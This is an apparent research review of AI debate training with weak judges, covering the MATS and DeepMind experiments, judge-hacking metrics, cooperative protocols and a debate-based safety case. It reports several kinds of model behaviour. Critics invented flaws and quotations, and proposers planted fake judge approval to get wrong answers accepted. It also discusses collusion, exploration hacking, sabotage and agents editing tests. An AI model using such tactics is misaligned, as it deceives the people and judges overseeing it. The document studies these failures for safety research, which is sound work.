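The transcripts show how this happened. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not the solution contained a mistake. For example, it would say that a solution fell short of a complete proof. In longer debates, the critic also learned to first say that the solution appeared correct and then denounce it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer.

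### How a proposer can learn from a harsh judge

The proposer can improve under such a judge because training compares its solutions with one another. For each problem, the MATS team subtracted the average of the proposer's eight rewards from each one. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, and the judge accepts one of the eight solutions. The average is 0.125, so the accepted solution scores +0.875 and each rejected one −0.125. The update makes solutions like the accepted one more likely, even though the proposer lost seven of the eight debates.

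Rewarding a proposer when a fixed weak judge accepts its solutions improves the proposer's accuracy as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 25% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution then receives five times as much reward on average, so the proposer learns to write more of them. If proposer accuracy rises from 50% to 80% while the two acceptance rates stay the same, judge accuracy falls from 60% to 39%, because the judge sees more correct solutions and rejects most of them. A fall in judge accuracy can therefore come partly from the proposer's improvement. In the MATS runs, the judge also became more likely to reject correct solutions, so the proposer's improvement doesn't fully explain the fall.

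The proposer learns nothing from a problem when the critic wins every debate about it. The judge rejects all eight solutions, so every reward equals the average.

The MATS result is only weak evidence that debate beats consultancy. The published curves come from one random seed, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. The team did not run a control with a fixed critic, so the gain may not depend on training the critic. It also limited each speech and each stretch of private reasoning to 768 tokens, or somewhat under 600 words. This is short for a hard competition problem, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish in time.

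The MATS team attributes the judge hacking to two rules of the game. The critic is always better off if the judge rejects the solution, even when the solution is right, and the critic has the last word. The team expects similar behaviour with other models and tasks. It suggests penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides write their closing statements at the same time. It doesn't know whether such changes would make the game robust or only lead critics to subtler tricks.

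### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the held-out validation problems. The trained model started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

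The researchers trained one speech at a time. The model wrote any earlier speeches once, then wrote several alternatives for the chosen speech and continued the debate from each one to a verdict. Only the chosen speech affected the update. With one solution and one critique per debate, about half of the examples trained the proposer. The researchers also used a quarter of the consultancy learning rate to keep two-player training stable, so debate took longer to reach its best accuracy.

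The proposer's reward is its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic receives the rest. Suppose one critique leaves a solution with seven of the eight votes and another leaves it with three. The proposer's rewards are 0.875 and 0.375, and the critic's are 0.125 and 0.625, so training makes the second critique more likely. The rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting one half from every reward would make it zero-sum without changing the incentives. With a single vote, each critique would receive either 0 or 1, and the model would need many more debates to learn which works better.

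The judge has instructions to rule only on whether the final answer is correct. To track how well it does this, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts. Each made-up case below has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

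| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 81% | 0.53 |
| After the proposer learns to hack it | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 |
| After the critic learns to hack it | 20 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 48% | 0.24 |

In the second case, judge accuracy still looks acceptable even though the judge accepts almost everything. Kenton and colleagues chose the coefficient because it falls to a similar level in both hacked cases. They define reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient during training.

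### What the critic changed

Under consultancy, the proposer's reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient steadily fell. Accuracy rose at first and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the training steps.

| Training | Number of runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 3 | 72.6% |
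| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% |

RLVR peaked at 77.3%, debate at 74.7%, and consultancy at 72.6%. Debate therefore closed about 45% (2.1/4.7) of the gap between consultancy and RLVR. The model started slightly below 66.7%, so consultancy achieved more than half of RLVR's total improvement, and the 45% applies only to the remainder.

The 45% figure depends heavily on RLVR's peak, which comes from a single run. If the true peak were 76.3% or 78.3%, the share would be about 57% or 37%, respectively. The four debate runs also differed in their word limits or prompts, though the researchers report that the runs behaved similarly. They estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

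Comparing peak accuracy also makes consultancy look better than it would be in practice. A developer needs correct answers to find the peak, and these aren't available for the tasks debate is meant for. Someone training by consultancy on such tasks would see only a rising reward and could easily continue until accuracy had fallen. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider debate's stability more important than its two-point lead in peak accuracy.

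The win rate can stay stable while both players improve at the same pace. To check for this, the researchers matched proposers and critics from nearby stages of training. Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycles between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had worried about in 2018.

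### How the unopposed proposer fooled the judge

Under consultancy, the proposer learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's own evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One published example is about a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. Over the day, the boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile in order. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer reasoned that any subset of letters 1 to 7 could still be in the pile and that the secretary would then type letter 9 first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. It added approving remarks from an imagined critic and judge and insisted several times that the answer was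 easy and correct, and the actual judge accepted the answer.

The secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one. Adding these over all the subsets gives 704.

This behaviour did not develop in debate, although the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one debate late in training, the proposer had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers and used a boundary value that no such numbers can produce. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge worked through the algebra and ruled against the proposer. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution misused the rule for geometric sequences. The judge checked the claim and rejected it.

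Simpler remedies did not work. When the judge compared two solutions side by side and picked the better one, the proposer hacked the judge sooner than under ordinary consultancy. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell further. Debates that allowed a draw, or that used a critic whose weights never changed, did no better than consultancy in early trials.

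The last of these results conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's simulation, *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, in which a prompted critic worked as well as an optimised one. Training may explain the difference, because a proposer that faces the same critic for many steps can learn what that critic overlooks. The early trials are not reported in enough detail to settle the question.

Kenton and colleagues also found that hacking carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When they trained on only a fifth of the data, accuracy on new problems under RLVR suffered much more than the judge's reward under consultancy. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, whereas a mathematical method helps only with some. A model could then learn habits from a few problems where the judge is easy to fool and use them everywhere.

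### Why the critic has a word limit

Opposed rewards were not enough to produce these results. In early runs, the critic's speech had no limit, and critiques grew much longer. The judge tended to believe longer critiques, so the critic soon won on almost every problem. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues now think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players.

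The restriction limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty proportional to any excess. It did not apply to the proposer's solution or to either player's private reasoning, so the critic could reason at any length when looking for mistakes but had to choose what to tell the judge. Peak accuracy was similar with all three limits. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game.

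The limit offsets an advantage the critic gets from moving second. The critic can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. A modest advantage may be useful because it forces the proposer to write more convincing solutions. But if the critic wins nearly every time, the proposer gets almost the same reward for right and wrong solutions.

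Limiting the length of critiques may leave a critic without room to explain a subtle error. The judge might then accept a wrong solution that a longer critique would have exposed, and training would reward the error. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but have not measured how often this happens. They would prefer a protocol or a stronger judge that could handle longer critiques.

The word limit also did not make the critic honest. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. Some of its objections identified steps the proposer had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number could be complex. These quibbles seldom won a majority of the eight votes but could win one or two, enough to earn some reward.

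The researchers tried two prompts for the critic. One told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and the other told it to make the strongest case against every solution. Training led to the same adversarial behaviour with both. The MATS team had similarly expected that the effect of prompts would fade with enough training and that the rules and rewards would determine the model's final behaviour.

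In a post about their results, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues a case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is innocent. On this view, it is acceptable for a critic to lie as long as the proposer's first answer becomes more accurate. They admit that their critics fell short of this role because many of the arguments were silly attempts to impress the judge with bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws.

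This view is reasonable as long as the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. A developer can check that on problems with known answers, but on other problems a judge that rejects most solutions might be either well informed or hacked.

### A weaker judge and an added round

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. They then compared consultancy, debate with a critique, and debate in which the proposer also wrote a rebuttal.

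The weakened judge was least reliable under consultancy, better with a critique, and best with a critique and a rebuttal. Proposer accuracy followed the same order, and with the rebuttal it nearly reached the level of ordinary debate under the normal judge. The rebuttal had shown no benefit with the normal judge, where a single critique was already enough to keep verdicts stable. This fits the earlier studies in which later speeches rarely helped, and suggests that the value of these speeches depends on how weak the judge is.

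The speeches were less encouraging. When the proposer couldn't reply, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could reply, it used capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer debates. Rebuttals may have helped by cancelling out the critic's bluffs rather than by explaining the solution better, but the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

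The weakened judge had a lower Matthews coefficient with a rebuttal than the normal judge had with only a critique, but both coefficients fell at a similar rate. A less accurate judge slows learning, but since proposer accuracy was also similar, the researchers suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start.

### Players with instructions to mislead

In another test, the proposer was instructed to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first it did so, and accuracy was very low. In one early example, its working ruled out every case it tried, and it then answered 1,024 without justification. Sometimes it mentioned in the visible solution that it was supposed to be wrong.

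Training overrode the instruction, and by the end the proposer simply solved the problems. Peak accuracy was similar to that of runs with the ordinary prompt under both consultancy and debate. Debate again had the higher peak and the more reliable judge. The proposer probably learned to ignore the instruction because a correct solution is easier to defend than a wrong one and so earns more reward.

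Using the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues then also gave the critic a misleading prompt that told it to attack correct solutions and defend wrong ones. The proposer's peak accuracy hardly fell, but the critic kept claiming arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge kept accepting those claims. The rewards help explain this. A critic loses reward for defending a wrong solution but gains reward for persuading the judge that a correct one is wrong, so the instruction to attack correct solutions matched what the game already rewarded.

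The researchers call prompted misalignment a relatively mild test. Only the prompt gives the model a reason to behave this way, and the effect was visible from the start. A model that had learned to mislead in earlier training might do so only on rare problems, and the judge's rewards would then seldom correct the habit.

### Teaching the critic with correct answers

The critic stopped improving early in the main runs, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether it had reached the limit of its ability. They used correct answers to train critics on solutions from a fixed proposer. They rewarded one critic for correctly classifying a solution as right or wrong, and another only if it led the judge to the correct verdict.

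The first critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, so the model was able to recognise errors. The second critic improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its first impression. Elasky and colleagues had found that a critic helps only if it recognises errors better than the judge does. This result suggests that such a critic may still struggle to convince the judge.

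The task was also harder than the critic's normal role in debate, where it gains only by attacking solutions. To be right about every solution, the critic had to support the correct ones as well as refute the incorrect ones.

### Why the judges fared differently

The two experiments emphasise judge hacking by different players, so their results may not conflict. The MATS team reports that hacking got worse, and its main problem was a critic that led the judge to reject correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues report that debate held hacking back, and their main result is that a critic stops the proposer from persuading the judge to accept wrong solutions. They also saw the critic take over whenever it could write as much as it liked.

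| | MATS | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B (Qwen in a second set of runs) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Harder levels of MATH | Similar to a more difficult competition |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | No limit |
| Critic's speeches | One or two, each at most 768 tokens | One, at most 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Proposer accuracy under consultancy | Rose | Rose, then fell |
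| Judge during debate training | Rejected more and more correct solutions | Remained reliable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues explain the difference mainly by task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognise most errors, so it had little left to learn. They think this is why the MATS team made it artificially weak by restricting its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' own model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

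Harder problems could give the critic more chances to win honestly, because the proposer gets more of them wrong. If a quarter of the solutions are wrong, an honest critic can win about a quarter of the debates. If only 5% are wrong, the critic has to lose nearly all of the debates or invent flaws. The incentive to invent flaws should therefore grow as the proposer improves. If this is right, Kenton and colleagues' game may have stayed balanced partly because their proposer stopped improving at about 75% accuracy, and the same word limit might fail with a proposer that is almost always right.

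The MATS team's explanation, that the critic is rewarded for every rejection and speaks last, cannot alone account for the difference, because both features were also present in Kenton and colleagues' standard debates. However, the MATS critics could write several times more than the 150 words Kenton and colleagues allowed, and they spoke twice in the debates where the judge's performance fell most sharply. Of these factors, only length has been tested directly. When Kenton and colleagues removed the word limit but kept the same models and problems, the critic dominated.

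The judge's strength probably also mattered. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, critics bluffed far more with the weakened judge, and the MATS team saw slower hacking when the stronger Qwen model was the judge. Neither team varied task difficulty or private reasoning on its own, so we can only guess how much each contributed.

The MATS proposer kept improving while its critic hacked the judge, but Kenton and colleagues' proposer lost accuracy when its critic had no word limit. This difference is still hard to explain. Their critic may have won so consistently that the proposer received too little useful reward.

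### What mathematics leaves untested

Each problem in these experiments has one agreed correct answer. Developers want to use debate on tasks without one, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long documents. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasion to be harder to tell from sound reasoning on those tasks, because the judge cannot settle a dispute by redoing a calculation.

On the other hand, judging by the final answer may make debate less effective for mathematics. Even if the critic finds a real flaw in the reasoning, the answer could still be correct by luck, so the judge has to solve the problem itself. Debate then loses part of the advantage of having the judge check only one disputed step. A judge that ruled on the reasoning might be easier to help, but the researchers would also need to know which solutions were sound.

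For less clear-cut tasks, Kenton and colleagues propose training with a small judge and measuring the results with a more powerful model that is kept out of training. This would detect tricks that work only on the small judge but miss any that work on both models, which is a serious gap because model judges often share their mistakes.

The judge in the main experiment was also not very weak. It could solve two thirds of the problems, while the best debate-trained proposer could solve about three quarters, and both models belonged to the same family. A person supervising a much more capable system would face a wider gap and make different mistakes. Kenton and colleagues point out that the experiment may still resemble a likely way of developing AI, in which one generation of a model is used to judge the next.

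The MATS team goes further and questions whether the judge should be weaker than the debaters at all. If new models are no less trustworthy than old ones, a developer might prefer the most capable one available as the judge. People would then have to judge only the small claims at the end of a debate and train the judge to agree with their judgments. But the Qwen judge drifted in the MATS runs, which shows that a judge as capable as the debaters can also become unreliable under this training.

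Neither team used human judges. Carro and colleagues, whose debates helped people more than they helped most models, still call preventing judge exploitation an open challenge. Liu and colleagues add that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. Nobody has yet trained debaters against a weak model judge and then measured how the tactics they learned affect people.

The experiments also assume that both players try to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned models could collude to mislead the judge, for instance by having the critic deliberately overlook certain errors. They expect training to discourage this if the models do not collude at the start, because a critic loses reward when it stays silent about an error. Competition mathematics gives the two players no obvious reason to cooperate, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where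 they might have one.

The researchers want accurate rewards mainly because they worry that a model rewarded for exploiting its supervisor's mistakes will learn a general habit of getting around what people want. For example, a coding agent might edit the tests that check its work and then behave similarly on other tasks. In their experiment, debate reduced such exploitation on the mathematics problems used for training, but they did not test whether the debate-trained model was more honest than the consultancy-trained one on other tasks.

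## Adding a weak judge and opposed rewards to an existing pipeline

A developer who already uses capability-oriented debate could try to convert it into safety debate one change at a time. Suppose three copies of a model each write a program to find the median of a list of numbers, read the other two programs, revise their own and then vote, much as in Du and colleagues' method. Two copies write programs that sort the list and return the middle item, which is wrong when the list has an even number of items. The third copy's program averages the two middle items in that case. Unless one of the first two copies revises its program, the wrong version wins by two votes to one.

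### How a group of equals learns

*Learning from Self-Debate* presents Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, a recent way to train models for such a group. A model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. Each solution earns +1 if its final answer matches the known answer and −1 otherwise. The researchers drop problems on which all eight solutions earn the same reward. For the rest, they show the model two of its solutions and have it write four or eight new ones, which earn rewards in the same way. Picking solutions with the two most common answers worked better overall than picking at random, probably because the model then had to choose between conflicting answers more often.

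After the new training, three copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 49.8% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks when they voted before discussion, and 54.4% after one round of discussion. Copies trained only to solve problems alone rose from 49.6% to 50.5%. The new training therefore seems to help the model use other copies' solutions. It also had the model write more solutions per problem, which may account for some of the gain.

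The paper extends Choi and colleagues' theory, in which discussion leaves the expected probability of a correct answer unchanged. Let A be the weight of the evidence behind a copy's current belief, and C the weight it adds in each round. Let δ be the extra weight that its own critique of the discussion gives to the right answer, beyond what its current belief would give. One round then raises the expected probability of a correct answer by

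δ / (A + C)

Since A grows by C every round, the gains shrink. If A and C both start at 10 and δ is 1, the first three rounds add 5, 3.3 and 2.5 percentage points. The copies' answers also become more alike, so the final vote corrects fewer errors. On three of the four benchmarks, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then declined.

This training lacks most of what defines safety debate. The rewards come from known answers rather than a judge, and no copy has the role of critic. Two copies that give the right answer both earn +1, and a copy gains nothing by exposing a mistake in another's solution, so the rewards are not opposed. The method also can't be used on tasks whose answers nobody can check, which are the tasks safety debate is meant for.

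### Six changes to the pipeline

The table lists the changes that would convert the coding pipeline. A change counts as tested alone if an experiment added or removed only that feature.

| Change | What it should secure | Closest experiment | Alone or in a bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, weaker judge replaces the vote | A verdict from outside the group, usable where no tests exist | Kenton and colleagues rewarded an unopposed proposer with a weaker judge's votes | Alone, but compared with known answers and debate, not with a vote |
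| One copy becomes a critic | A specific objection that the judge can check | Elasky and colleagues showed judges solutions with and without a critique | Alone, without training |
| Opposed rewards | A reason for the critic to look for flaws and report them | The training runs by Kenton and colleagues and the MATS team | In a bundle with the critic and the training |
| Training on the verdict | Better programs without known answers | The same training runs | With a judge only, and with the whole game |
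| A limit on the critic's words | Verdicts that do not depend on who writes more | Early runs by Kenton and colleagues without a limit | Alone |
| An audit set with known answers | A warning when the judge becomes unreliable | All the training runs used known answers to measure progress | Not tested as a warning for tasks without answers |

The vote fails on the median task because two copies make the same mistake, and a reward based on the vote would reinforce it. A separate judge can disagree with the majority, but a weaker judge may miss the mistake too. Since every voter is more capable than the judge, this change alone could easily lower accuracy. It is meant to reward qualities that tests don't cover, such as whether a program is secure or does what the user meant. Where good tests exist, the developer should keep using them. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about known answers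 in general.

### What the critic adds

The converted pipeline needs a critic because equal proposers have little reason to engage with one another. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that they first tried a debate between two proposers. They abandoned it after realising that debaters have no incentive to respond to each other if the judge scores each only on its own answer.

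In the median example, one copy becomes the proposer, another becomes the critic, and the third is no longer needed. The critic could point out that the program returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 10, whose median is 2.5. A judge can check this even if it could not have written the program.

Two conditions in the post also show what the critic contributes by itself. In one, the judge saw only the proposer's solution. In the other, it also saw the critic's opening speech, with no further speeches. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on right and wrong solutions.

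| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 |
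| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 |

The critic helped a good deal in four of the eight cases and made little difference in the others. Comparing debate with a judge that sees only the solution is stricter than the usual comparison with consultancy, in which the proposer goes on defending its solution. On mathematics, for example, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 with the solution alone, 0.682 after a full consultancy and 0.746 after a full debate. The critic only undid the harm from the proposer's extra speeches, though debate would look like a clear gain if compared with consultancy alone. A developer should test a critic against a judge that reads only the program.

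### Opposed rewards and training

The effect of the opposed rewards is much harder to determine, because Kenton and colleagues changed several things at once when they compared debate with consultancy. They added a critic, rewarded it for the votes the proposer lost, trained it, and cut the learning rate to a quarter. Slower learning could explain part of the delay in judge hacking, but it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak in accuracy. Their early trials with a fixed critic suggest that the critic has to be trained, but Arcadia Alignment's simulation suggests that it doesn't.

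Elasky and colleagues propose a reward scheme that would keep some opposition while letting the critic agree with the proposer. If the two disagree, the winner gets a reward and the loser gets a penalty. If they agree, both get a penalty if they are wrong and nothing if they are right.

Penalizing critics for losing could make them less inclined to invent flaws. Under the rewards that Kenton and colleagues used, a critic that attacks a correct program and wins one of the judge's eight votes receives 0.125, which is more than it would get by conceding. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1, the same critic should attack only when it expects to win more than half the time. The scheme's weak point is the penalty for both models supporting a wrong answer. Without known answers, only the judge can impose that penalty, and it never will if it trusts any answer both models support.

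The developer also has to restrict what the critic can write, since Kenton and colleagues' critics won almost every debate when they had no length limit. For code, requiring every objection to include an input on which the program fails may work better than a word limit. The developer could then run the program instead of relying on the judge, but the rule would exclude objections about design or security that no single input can demonstrate.

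### The audit set

Once training starts, the reward can rise because the programs are better or because the judge has become easier to fool. Regularly running an audit set of tasks with known answers, kept out of training, can help the developer tell which is happening. The developer should track separately how often the judge accepts right programs and wrong ones, since hacking by either player may not show in a single accuracy figure.

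The set may need to be large. Suppose it yields 200 programs, 100 of them wrong, and the judge accepts 10 of the wrong ones. A rise to 20 is about two standard errors, so the developer would only just notice it. If the proposer improves until only 20 of the 200 programs are wrong, the same doubling is a rise from two accepted programs to four, which could easily be chance. The developer could add wrong programs from earlier in training, but these would not contain any tricks the proposer has learned since.

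The known answers also have to be correct. Elasky and colleagues dropped two code benchmarks, BigCodeBench and APPS, because of poor labels. They also dropped a third, HumanEval+, because their models had already solved about as much of it as the labels allowed. An audit set with correct labels still covers only tasks with known answers. The training experiments used known answers to detect hacking on the same kind of problem the models trained on, so they don't show whether an audit on testable programs would reveal hacking on security or design questions.

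### A weak supervisor without the full game

A developer might want to make only part of the conversion. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used a weaker supervisor and debaters with opposite sides, but did not reward debaters for winning. Weak-to-strong generalisation means training a strong model on a weaker model's labels in the hope that the strong model will outperform the weaker one.

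In the experiment, two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model argued for three turns over whether an answer was correct. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then learned to classify answers from the question, the debate and the true label. The researchers trained four such supervisors, each on a different set of debates, and averaged their predictions to label new questions. They then trained the larger model on those labels.

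They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

"Student" is the large model's accuracy after training on weak labels, "weak" is the small model's accuracy after training without debates, and "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy after training on true labels. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the method recovered (92.6 − 90.0) / (93.4 − 90.0), or 76.5%, of the gap between weak and ceiling. Ordinary weak labels recovered 44.1%.

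These percentages make small differences look large. The student's accuracy on SciQ was only 1.1 points higher than with ordinary weak labels, and the gains on the other three datasets were 0.6 or 0.7 points. On one of those three, a human preference dataset, the weak model scored 48.8% and the ceiling was 50.8%. Recovering 70% of that gap means little, because all the models scored close to chance.

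Most of the benefit came from averaging over supervisors. With a single supervisor that had read debates, the student was at most 0.2 points more accurate than with ordinary weak labels. Four supervisors that had all learned from the same debates were hardly better than one, so the variety of debates seems to have mattered. In the follow-up to Arcadia Alignment's simulation, averaging over many critiques also helped more than searching for the strongest one.

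*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes a simpler version, in which the weak model reads the last round of a debate and labels the answer itself. Lang and colleagues instead trained their supervisors on true labels. In the coding pipeline, their method would mean training the judge on tasks that have tests before using it on tasks that don't. This is sensible, but the judge would have practised only on debaters that weren't rewarded for misleading it. The researchers also acknowledge that the gap between the two models was modest.

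### When cooperation does better

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the models should oppose each other. They gave expert-level multiple-choice questions to two pairs of models (GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking). They kept 620 questions on which the models in a pair disagreed and one was right.

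In the debate condition, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In the cooperative condition, the models looked for the crux, the point their disagreement depended on. After each turn, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's, and the exchange ended when they agreed. A weaker model then read the transcript and gave its own answer.

Judges were right 62.1% of the time after cooperation and 49.2% after debate, but the advantage depended on the judges' strength. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges. For the two stronger groups of judges, it did worse than debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points.

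A short calculation based on their theory shows why. Suppose a judge that has to choose between two conflicting answers picks the right one with probability q. In debate, its accuracy is q. In the cooperative version, suppose the models agree on the right answer with probability a and on the wrong one with probability b, and the judge accepts whatever they agree on. If they don't agree, it has to choose as before. Its accuracy is then

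a + q(1 − a − b)

This is greater than q whenever a / (a + b) is greater than q, so cooperation does better if the models' agreements are right more often than the judge's own choices. If the judge can only guess between two answers, the models need only agree on the truth more often than on an error. A developer could estimate both rates on the audit set.

The judge contributed very little to the cooperative result. The models nearly always reached agreement, and the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the 62.1% mostly measures how often the two models settled on the right answer. Always trusting the more accurate model in each pair would have given 64.6%. Debate also did worse than showing the judge arguments from two models that never interacted (57.0%), so these debates seem to have made the judge's task harder.

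Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are broadly honest and consider both protocols similarly vulnerable if one is not. This probably understates the risk of cooperation. GPT-4o switched to the other model's answer in 86% of its recorded moves, and in 36% it gave up a right answer for a wrong one. A dishonest partner that refused to change its answer might often have persuaded GPT-4o, and the judge would almost certainly have accepted the result, whereas in debate one model would still have been arguing for the right answer.

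The experiment also involved no training, so no model had learned to win or to persuade the judge. If the developer rewarded both models whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, the models could earn nearly the full reward by agreeing on anything. Irving and colleagues rejected shared rewards in 2018 because of this kind of collusion. Opposition may therefore be unnecessary, or even harmful, when a developer only wants answers from models that are already fairly trustworthy. The case for opposition is stronger when the judge's verdict is used for training, although nobody has yet trained models under both protocols to compare them.

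### What a claim of honesty would still require

If a converted pipeline trains well, that would show only that its programs satisfy one judge and pass an audit. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, describes what else a developer would need to show. A safety case gives a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that people can use a system safely in a particular setting. The sketch concerns an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. It defines honesty as giving correct answers.

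The developer would first need evidence that the model explores well. A model might engage in what researchers call exploration hacking, avoiding certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a critic might never mention one type of security flaw, and its reward would level off as if it had nothing left to learn. One proposed check is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that the proposer had not been holding back. But when one model plays both roles, the critic may be holding back too. Buhl and colleagues say they do not yet know how to obtain robust guarantees.

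Training would also have to converge to a point where neither player could do much better by switching to any other strategy. A flat reward curve shows only that small changes in strategy have stopped helping, and the levelling off that Kenton and colleagues observed shows no more than that.

To rely on the judge, the developer needs upper bounds on how often people are systematically wrong about the questions that decide debates and on how far a model judge departs from those people. Random errors should average out during training, but systematic ones will not. Trial debates with known answers could help estimate the first bound, though the result may not carry over to questions that nobody can check. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

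Finally, the errors that remain have to be tolerable in deployment. The sketch assumes that the agent works in an offline data centre, which the company resets after each task, and that no small number of bad actions can do unacceptable harm. Debate and retraining continue throughout deployment. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the total loss then grows at most in proportion to

ρk√T + ρεT

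Here ρ is the most harm a single decision can do, k is the number of decisions between updates, T is the total number of decisions, and ε is the error rate after training. More frequent updates reduce the first term but not the second.

The coding pipeline would have trouble meeting this condition. Suppose a model makes 2,000 decisions on a task and 0.5% of them are bad, or ten on average. That may be acceptable if sabotage requires 30 bad decisions, but a single hidden backdoor in a program can be enough. The sketch treats every error as the worst possible one because a scheming model could save its errors for where they do the most damage. This part of the argument also depends on continued checking, which a developer gives up by discarding the critic after training and keeping only the proposer's first answer, as Kenton and colleagues would.

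Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally because they mostly justify a system after its development, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to guide efforts to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This objection applies less to the debate sketch than to most alignment cases, since the sketch begins by choosing a setting in which mistakes do limited harm. The developer of the coding pipeline could likewise decide which programs the model may write, and assess what damage one bad program could cause, before choosing a judge.
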